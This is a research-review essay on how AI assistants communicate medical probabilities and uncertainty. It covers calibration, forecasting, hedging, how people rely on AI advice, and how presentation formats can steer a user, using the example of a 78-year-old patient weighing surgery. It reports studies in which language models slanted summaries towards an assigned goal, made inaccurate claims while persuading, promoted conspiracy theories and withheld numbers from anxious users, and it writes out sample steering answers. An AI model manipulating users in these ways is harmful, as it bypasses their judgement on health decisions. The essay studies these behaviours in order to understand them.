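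The purpose-built model was well calibrated for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but for only one at Providence, although the researchers had trained it separately on each source. Even a good calculator therefore needs checking on patients like the ones who will use it. It also needs correct inputs. If the woman doesn't mention that she gets breathless, or the assistant enters the wrong kidney result, a validated calculator will return a precise figure that doesn't apply to her.

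Many studies would miss these problems. According to *CURA* (2026), a paper on predicting risk from clinical notes, the vast majority of studies of clinical language models mainly measure how well the models separate high-risk from low-risk patients, and do little to check calibration. A model that reported double each patient's true risk would still rank patients perfectly, but it would tell the woman that 30 of 100 people like her die, when the true number is 15.

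### How well AI forecasts public events

The best evidence for trusting an assistant's own estimates comes from forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline, though the company has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

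*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more recent contest that used current human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of system still matters a lot, since a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

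Wang and colleagues tested general models, which are closer to what ordinary users have. They asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only what was public by then. On the 54 questions with a matching betting market, six of the models did about as well as the market price. Without searching, all eight did worse than the market.

To check calibration, the researchers sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the share of those events that happened. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate overall. With so few questions in each band, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a gap of 5 or 6 points by chance. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have been very well calibrated on these questions,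 while Claude Opus 5.5 probably was not.

On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than someone who always says 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get this result. If they say "75%" every time, the event fails to happen a quarter of the time, and on those questions 50% would have scored better.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an assistant can forecast the woman's recovery as well as it forecasts a central bank's decision, for three reasons:

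- **Public information.** News articles discuss the central bank, but not the woman. Even the health questions in such tests tend to be about things like drug approvals.
- **Market prices.** On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten it. Nobody can give the assistant a market price for the woman's survival.
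- **Conditions.** She needs to know what would happen if she had the operation and what would happen if she declined. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the open questions about AI forecasting. They are hard to check because she will only ever take one of the two options.

### Confidence is a poor filter

An assistant's stated confidence may be almost useless for deciding when it should give its own estimates. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked 15 chatbots how urgently people in 112 invented psychiatric cases needed care, and how confident the chatbots were in their answers. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, depending on the chatbot, but 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high". The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 answers that treated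 an emergency as less urgent than it was.

These ratings measured the assistant's confidence in a category, not the probability of an outcome. They still show why "I'm confident that your risk is 20 in 100" should not reassure the woman much. She would learn more if she knew whether the 20 came from a register, a calculator or the assistant's own judgement. Training can improve calibration, but an assistant that states its confidence may not have had that training.

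### Anxious users get fewer numbers

Sometimes the user already has a probability in words, such as "rare" or "common", and asks the assistant what it means. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) reports a March 2025 test of how four models answer such questions, with 800 prompts for each model. Simulated patients asked about ten of these words. The researchers varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and counted how often the model gave no number. In a second experiment, they instructed the models to give one.

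| Model | No number, all questions | No number, severe condition | No number, anxious wording | Meaning of "common" when required to give a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 65.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% | 16.5% |

Anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.63 (95% interval 3.47 to 6.19), so if half of calm questions got no number, about 82% of anxious ones would get none. A severe condition multiplied the odds by 3.25 (2.46 to 4.30). Anxious patients also got answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

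People tend to think a "common" side effect is far more frequent than the word means in a medicine leaflet. If a model answers a frightened person with several gentle paragraphs and no number, it leaves that impression in place and could easily make the fear worse.

When made to answer, the models put "common" at 36% on average, more than three times the 10% upper limit on a European leaflet. In most cases, the number a model gave for a word also changed significantly with the severity of the condition or the patient's anxiety. An assistant should look up the side effect's actual frequency instead of interpreting the word.

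These models are now old, and newer ones may well behave differently. Johnson and Gaissmaier found less avoidance in newer models, though on a different task, answering questions about preventive care. Language models rated the answers and classified 98% of those from 2025 as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for information, compared with 85% of those from 2026.

### Turning a number into words

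An assistant that has a good probability estimate can still distort it when putting it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this step separately in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They simulated a prediction model's output and asked nine language models to describe it.

Each simulated prediction was a list of 100 possible values for a probability. The researchers drew them from a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1, with two settings. The mode *m*, where the curve peaks, says how likely the event is. The setting *k* acts like the number of past cases behind the estimate, so a higher *k* means less uncertainty. The usual parameters of the beta distribution are then

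α = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1

Combining ten values of *m* from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten values of *k* from 50 to 950 gave 100 distributions. The contexts ranged from cancer prediction to restaurant recommendations. For each prediction, a language model had to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

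The calibration score in this experiment checks whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers by comparing pairs of predictions that received different phrases. A pair counts 1 if the stronger phrase went with the higher number, 0.5 if the numbers were equal and 0 if it went with the lower number. The researchers divided the total by the maximum possible and subtracted a penalty for phrases the model never used. Without the penalty, choosing phrases at random would score about 0.5. The experiment had no real outcomes to check the predictions against, so the score does not measure their accuracy.

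GPT-5.4, the best of the nine, scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its phrases also matched the meanings experts give them to within 8 percentage points on average. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them *m* and *k* directly did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

However, the low score for uncertainty depends partly on how uncertainty is measured. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used the variance of each distribution, or how widely its values are spread, instead of *k*. The two measures can rank the same predictions differently. For example, a prediction with *m* = 0.05 and *k* = 50 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, while one with *m* = 0.45 and *k* = 150 has about 4.0. The second is more certain by *k* because it is based on more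 cases, but the first is more certain by variance because its values lie closer together. A language model that judged certainty by the spread of the 100 values it was shown would lose points for a sensible answer when scored by *k*. Even so, 0.57 is a weak result for the best model.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The study also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

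*When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon) describes an earlier University of Southern California study in which older models such as GPT-4 gave significantly different numbers from people for 13 of 17 probability phrases. GPT-4 often put "likely" at about 80%, compared with about two thirds for people.

The studies don't support a simple correction, such as taking 10 percentage points off whatever a model calls "likely". For "possible", the models in Jackson and colleagues' experiment averaged 30%, lower than people's average, while those tested by Petridis and colleagues averaged 51%, which is higher. It is also unclear whether whole answers lead readers to overestimate or underestimate risk. If a model uses "unlikely" to mean 25% and the reader takes it to mean 18%, the reader will underestimate the risk. Yet Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models tend to choose phrases that overstate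 the risk. The studies used different models, words and instructions, so an assistant that has a number should give it.

### Is a weak number worse than none?

An assistant has good reason to withhold numbers that are only its own estimates. "20 in 100" looks like the result of a count, and the woman may remember it long after she forgets that the assistant was guessing. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that inaccurate survival estimates could harm patients psychologically, and that clinicians or insurers could misuse them to deny care.

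But an assistant can withhold the number and still pass on the estimate. If it tells the woman "people in your situation usually recover well", or describes her back in her own kitchen by spring, it is relying on the same weak judgement about how likely recovery is, and making that judgement harder to see. Putting the estimate into words also adds error, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found even when the models knew the exact figure. The reader can add more by misinterpreting the words.

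A number is at least easier to challenge. If the assistant says "about 20 in 100, but this is my own estimate", the surgeon can reply that the hospital's rate is 12. "Usually recover well" is much harder to correct. The woman also can't tell from a vague word like "unlikely" that the evidence is poor, because people use the same word for a 10% risk based on data from 50,000 patients. An assistant that wants to withhold a weak estimate therefore has to avoid implying it through words or stories too.

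As with a range, a rough estimate is good enough unless its error could change the choice. On the same assumptions as before, if the woman values life with daily help at 0.4, the operation is the better option unless the death rate is above 32 in 100. An assistant that estimated 20 could be wrong by 10 points in either direction without changing her decision. If she values it at 0.75, the turning point is about 16 in 100. She would then lean towards declining on an estimate of 20, even though the operation would be slightly better at the true rate of 15. In that case she would need a figure from her own hospital, and the assistant would help her most by telling her to ask for it.

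## What do people do with uncertain advice from a language model?

The assistant might tell the 78-year-old woman, "I'm not sure, but I'd put your risk of dying within a year at about 20 in 100." She could ignore the warning, discount the number, check with her surgeon or stop using the assistant. Researchers have seen all of these reactions in experiments. But most of the experiments used factual questions, where the assistant's answer is either right or wrong. We can therefore learn from them how people respond to the assistant's confidence, but much less about how they respond to an outcome probability.

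### Starting an answer with "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

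| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People did best without the AI. When the AI was wrong, 33% of those who saw its unhedged answers got the question right, compared with 65% of those who saw no AI answer. First-person hedges reduced this harm but also made people less keen to use the system.

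The paper concludes that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, because impersonal hedges did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, which weakens this conclusion.

Whether a hedge helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered the share of correct answers from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, hedging at random therefore changes accuracy by about

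8.4(1 − *a*) − 3.0*a* percentage points

That is a gain of 2.7 points for an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment. The gain disappears once the AI is right about 74% of the time, and at 90% it becomes a loss of 1.9 points. These are rough estimates, but they show why an assistant that is usually right should hedge mainly on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

The wording also affected where people thought the uncertainty came from. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 52% attributed it to a hard question or to conflicting or unreliable information, and 7% to the limits of the AI. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 41% and 21%. If an assistant failed to find the death rate for an operation, "it's not clear how many people die" could wrongly suggest that doctors don't know either, so "I couldn't find a reliable figure" would be more accurate.

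### Long answers seem more reliable

People are poor at judging how likely a model's ordinary answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans three older models' answers to exam and trivia questions and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants could not see.

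When people read the models' usual explanations, they tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people's confidence and 50% for guessing.

The researchers then varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People trusted "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models tested by Jackson and colleagues gave anxious patients longer answers with fewer numbers. This is more worrying if length makes answers seem more reliable, because patients may then put more trust in less informative answers.

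Steyvers and colleagues found that people's estimates were closer to the truth when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They based this on matching cases selected from ratings they had already collected, and did not test a system that adjusts its wording to its confidence.

Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help without a better alternative. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could use only the model and their own knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

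Kim and colleagues' participants could also search the web themselves. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing so when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't. The 78-year-old woman could similarly ask her surgeon.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single warning at the top may not help much. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed warnings on 192 American graduates who didn't work in medicine. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw words highlighted in red, with darker shades where the model was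 less certain.

| | None shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, whereas a warning should make them agree less. One problem may be that the shading showed how predictable each word was, not whether the claim was true. A model that splits its probability between "large" and "big" gives each word a fairly low probability, although either would be correct.

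The diagram's drawback was that people checked the AI's answers less. They clicked on its sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without checking elsewhere, but these people were no more accurate. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how the model calculated its uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects.

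Perhaps people need help deciding what to do about a doubtful claim once they have noticed it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and suggests why each may be wrong and how to respond. In a small fact-checking test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently and with less effort with the tool than when they saw only confidence cues. The same approach could suit medical advice. For example, next to "about 20 in 100", an assistant could write "this is my own estimate, and your choice could change if the true figure is below 16".

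Before building the tool, Mei and colleagues asked 12 daily users of language models to mark passages that seemed uncertain. Very specific details often made these users suspicious, whereas in the conjunction fallacy, added detail makes a story seem more likely. But the users had been asked to look for problems, and a patient reading about her own recovery may be less critical.

### Why good answers did not become good decisions

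In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions and fixed the answers in advance. Real users have to describe their own situation, which can introduce new errors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in cases written by doctors. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups talked to a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

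The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full case. Most of that success was lost on the way to the user's final answer:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model's replies to a user | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| User's final answer | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |

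The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13) compared with people who used a model. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. Models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average, while people using them did so at most 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

Part of the loss came from what users typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

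Users also did little better than random when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of those were relevant.

A user who reads that a headache could be a migraine, a sinus infection or a bleed has no way to weigh the three explanations. Best and worst cases presented without counts have a similar weakness. Saying how likely each explanation is, and which would be dangerous to miss, might have helped people choose, but Bean and colleagues did not test this. The probabilities would also have had to be accurate.

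They also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each case did not predict which cases real people would struggle with. A company that tests its assistant only on simulated users could easily miss these failures.

The data come from 2024, and current models are much better at medicine. But even the older models could usually name a relevant condition when given the full case, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. Better models may prompt users with better questions, or they may only widen the gap between the answers a model can give and what users take away.

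A more structured conversation seems promising. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two versions of an assistant designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 American users of Google's health app. People who used the designed assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated those conversations more comprehensive. However, participants answered a survey straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether their appointments went better.

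Medical training doesn't fully protect people from a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with a model that was sometimes wrong. The model made them more accurate, but they relied on some of its wrong answers. A patient who takes an assistant's estimate to her doctor can't assume that the doctor will catch every error.

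### The same financial advice in three styles

One of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". To find out how much the style of advice matters, researchers have to keep its content the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, did this with 285 Americans, who each rated advice on four financial decisions. The facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation stayed the same, but the advice came in one of three styles:

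- **AI style:** neutral and analytical.
- **Expert style:** structured and based on principles, like a financial planner's.
- **Community style:** informal and based on experience, like a post in an online forum.

The expert style scored better than the AI style on nine of ten measures, including clarity, trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to medium, from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Most of them also appeared when the advice had no source label, so prejudice against AI does not fully explain them.

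The community style was easier to read than the AI style (by 0.53 standard deviations), but people thought its source was less knowledgeable and were no more willing to rely on it. They also thought the community style acknowledged risks and uncertainties less well (by 0.17), although the facts were the same. An assistant that turns a table of outcomes into a friendly account of someone's experience may therefore make the risks less noticeable, even if it includes them all.

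Labels could also change people's opinions. People rated AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher, both for overall quality and for how well it fit the situation, when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. Correct labels made little difference.

Kapadia and colleagues measured what people thought of short pieces of advice about someone else's money, and nobody had to act on it. The experiment can't show whether scenarios work better than numbers, because every version contained the same numbers. Each style also combined a tone, a structure and a way of reasoning, so it is unclear which of these made the expert style more popular.

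### How often people follow an assistant's advice

People often act on advice from language models about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A representative sample of 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, career or relationship issue of their own, while a control group talked about hobbies.

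Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 60% said the same. The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 76% alone, because some people may say they followed any advice they were given, or may count something they would have done anyway.

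Giving the model personal details about users raised the share of users who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, but the researchers did not experimentally vary how surprising the advice was, so surprise may not be the cause.

Luettgau and colleagues warn that people did not rely on the advice less when the stakes were higher. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. But few of the conversations involved decisions comparable to one about major surgery. Only seven participants received advice in the highest of five stakes categories, which combined how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the suggested action was.

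People in the advice groups had slightly lower wellbeing straight after the conversation than people who talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. The study did not measure how good people's decisions were, and a conversation that makes someone face a difficult choice may be unpleasant and still lead to a better decision.

Some evidence suggests that people consider the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. This supports giving the reasons behind a recommendation, though Steyvers and colleagues' results show that an explanation's length may also impress people.

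An assistant can also affect whether people follow advice from others. In the healthcare experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients randomly given access to a chatbot said they were less likely to comply with medical advice. They were also less satisfied and found it harder to communicate with their doctors. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to the caution that developers train into chatbots, but does not report whether patients were better or worse off overall. Some may have had good reason to question a treatment.

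### What the experiments leave out

None of the main experiments here gave one group scenarios and another probabilities for the same personal decision. Kim, Steyvers, Villavicencio and their colleagues varied how confident the assistant seemed in a factual answer. Kapadia and colleagues varied the style but not the figures. Bean, Luettgau and their colleagues studied whole conversations but did not compare ways to present possible outcomes.

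Results about factual answers may not apply to outcomes, because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If an assistant is unsure whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, the user can look it up, but the woman can't find out in advance whether she will survive the operation. A warning that prompts her to search for certainty could therefore delay her decision without improving it.

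The usual measures, such as whether people agree with a wrong answer, don't carry over either, because a preference-sensitive choice has no answer that is right for everyone. Researchers would have to judge it as the trials of decision aids did, by how well the person understood the options and whether the choice matched their values.

Patients also use assistants over much longer periods than these experiments cover. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks as they used language models during their care to weigh decisions, prepare for conversations with doctors, understand medical terms and get emotional support. Someone who returns to an assistant this often may ask about the same operation several times and get a hopeful story one day and a death rate the next. Experiments in which people see each answer once can't show which of these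 the person would remember when deciding.

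## Which format is easiest to use to steer a user?

An assistant can tell the 78-year-old woman only true things and still push her towards surgery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. Paltering is a form of manipulation, which is influence that works by distorting or bypassing a person's judgement.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. They count manipulation as a harm in itself, regardless of its outcome. If an assistant scares the woman into an operation that happens to suit her values, it has still bypassed her judgement.

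Their definition covers only deliberate influence, but an assistant can mislead users just as badly when nobody intends it to. The models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave anxious patients fewer numbers, although no one had told them to. The difference affects the remedy, because a regulator can forbid a hospital to make its assistant promote surgery, but people will find an unintended bias only if someone measures the assistant's answers.

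### What each format leaves to the speaker

Every statement in this table could be true of the woman's operation. (The figures for the first month are new and invented. In that month, 10 of 100 people die after the operation and 1 of 100 without it.)

| What the speaker chooses | To promote the operation | To discourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | "It cuts your chance of needing daily help by three quarters." | "It triples your chance of dying within a year." |
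| Framing | "85 of 100 patients survive the year." | "15 of 100 patients die within the year." |
| Time span | "Of 90 patients who get through the first month, 85 survive the year." | "Ten times as many people die in the first month." |
| Comparison group | "8 in 100 die among patients who can climb stairs." | "20 in 100 die among patients with diabetes." |
| End of a range | "The death rate may be as low as 10 in 100." | "The death rate may be as high as 22 in 100." |
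| Scenario | She cooks in her own kitchen by spring. | She dies on a ventilator. |

The evidence of steering is strongest for relative risks and framing. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies of how people respond to a difference between two probabilities. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more inclined to act when shown a relative risk than when shown the two absolute risks or the difference between them. The other three findings showed no significant difference. A relative risk leaves out the starting risk, so a drug that "halves your risk" may lower it from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100, or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

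An opponent of surgery could instead say that about three people must have the operation for one more to live independently. This format is called the number needed to treat, and in six of seven findings it persuaded people less than other formats did.

Framing is also graded "strong", though on the basis of only three findings. The grade reflects how well the findings agree, not the size of the effect. People were more willing to choose a treatment when its benefit was described as avoiding a loss. "It cuts the share who die or need daily help from 65 to 30 in 100" should therefore attract more patients than "it raises the share who live independently from 35 to 70 in 100", although both describe the same change. When people compare a gamble with a certain outcome, framing can shift their choice in either direction, depending on whether the certain outcome is good or bad.

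A speaker who gives both absolute risks can still steer the user somewhat by how they word them. There is moderate evidence that people worry less about side effects when they read the risk as a baseline plus an increase. "5 of 100 die anyway, and the operation adds 10" would then sound milder than "15 of 100 die, compared with 5".

The evidence on time spans is too weak to use. In one experiment, a stop-smoking treatment seemed more effective over one month than over twelve, but smokers relapse over time, so the figures differed as well as the time span.

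An assistant can also steer a user with false precision. A death rate of "15.3%" looks like the result of a large study, when the hospital may have counted only a few hundred patients. It's unclear whether such precision makes people more likely to act, and Benda and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite, with people slightly more responsive to a reduction of 33.00% than to one of 33.33%. The greater harm is that false precision hides how uncertain the figure is. Their review found no study of how ranges affect the way people compare two probabilities, so we don't know how much "as high as 22" would sway a user.

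Scenarios give the speaker more freedom to steer. Each option can end in independence, daily help or death, so there are nine ways to pair an ending for the operation with an ending for declining. If the woman would rather need help than die, three pairs favour the operation, three favour declining and three are ties. A patient drawn at random from the operation group would do better than one drawn from the group that declined 46% of the time and worse 20% of the time, but the speaker can describe whichever pair supports the choice they want her to make. The speaker also chooses which ending comes first and which gets the vivid details that make it seem more likely.

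### Two true answers

An assistant that wants the woman to have the operation could give her only numbers:

> "The operation doubles your chance of living independently a year from now, and cuts your chance of needing daily help by three quarters. Of 100 people like you who have it, 85 are alive a year later."

One that wants her to decline could give her only scenarios:

> "After the operation you could catch pneumonia, spend three weeks on a ventilator and die without seeing your home again. If you decline, you could be home on Thursday, and next spring you could still be making your own breakfast and walking to the shops."

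The numbers look complete, but they leave out how many people die without the operation, and she cannot work it out. Let *i* be the number of people, out of 100 who decline, who live independently. Then 2*i* live independently after the operation. Since 85 are alive, 85 − 2*i* need daily help. That is a quarter of the number who need help without the operation, which must be 4(85 − 2*i*). The rest of those who decline have died:

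100 − *i* − 4(85 − 2*i*) = 7*i* − 240

In her case *i* is 35, which gives 5 deaths. But the answer would also be true if *i* were 40. Then 40 of every 100 people who declined the operation would die, and the operation would be better in every respect.

She could expose the gap by asking how many of the people who decline are alive after a year. The answer is 95, which an auditor can confirm from the hospital's records. Nobody can check the scenarios this way, because they would be true whether 1 in 1,000 patients died after the operation or half of them did. To learn how often each ending happens, she would need to ask for numbers.

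### Who would notice?

Numbers are therefore easier to check, but somebody has to notice when one is missing. Checking that every fact is present can also miss steering. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 language models on summarising 160 decisions, each with three facts for an option and three against. One version of the task asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model a role and a goal, such as enrolling more families in a health plan.

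The models with a goal still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral summaries, and kept most of the figures, but they changed the order and the wording. In every 100 pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable fact, they put the favourable one first about 11 more times than the neutral summaries did. An $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs became "just $8,900", and a lack of cover outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net".

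The neutral summary of the same plan was also slightly slanted, though nobody had asked for a slant. It called the family's costs "unpredictable", a judgement that appeared nowhere in the six facts.

Human readers missed much of the distortion. Two annotators who could see all six facts compared neutral and goal-driven summaries without knowing which was which. They picked the goal-driven summary as more misleading in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs that the researchers' measure scored as most distorted, and in 14% on the 25 least distorted pairs. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where people and models tried to persuade others of wrong answers, judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations.

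Scenarios without counts are the easiest format to slant without the user noticing, followed by a relative risk given on its own. The hardest to slant is a set of absolute counts that covers every outcome of both options in the same group over the same period, though the speaker still chooses the group, the period and the adjectives.

### Do facts or stories persuade more?

A format that is easy to slant may still persuade poorly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models given the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, beat the simple instruction by more than 1.4 points.

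The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since telling another model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of apparent facts, and a patient who receives 25 claims in a few minutes has little chance to weigh them.

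Other recent work is mostly consistent with this. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that could use evidence but was not told to persuade lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points out of 100, while one that was told to persuade but could not use evidence lowered it by 3.8. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for factual arguments had uneven effects on persuasion. *ARGUS* (2026) found that arguments in an online debating forum were more likely to change minds if they had more features of a story, though the people who tell stories there may also argue better in other ways.

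These results are about opinions, where a speaker can always find more facts. The woman has six numbers to take in, and medical experiments show that stories can sway people who already have the statistics.

Requiring an assistant to be truthful reduces steering but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, and belief rose by 11.9 points. When the model also had to use accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may explain some of that rise, but a misleading selection of true statements could also raise belief. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Such refusals would not protect the woman,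 because an assistant can have good reasons to recommend either option.

Prose explanations can also make people less critical of a model's prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and some also read a prose explanation of it. People who read a neutrally worded explanation followed the model more often than those who saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate, apparently because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

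### Steering people's choices

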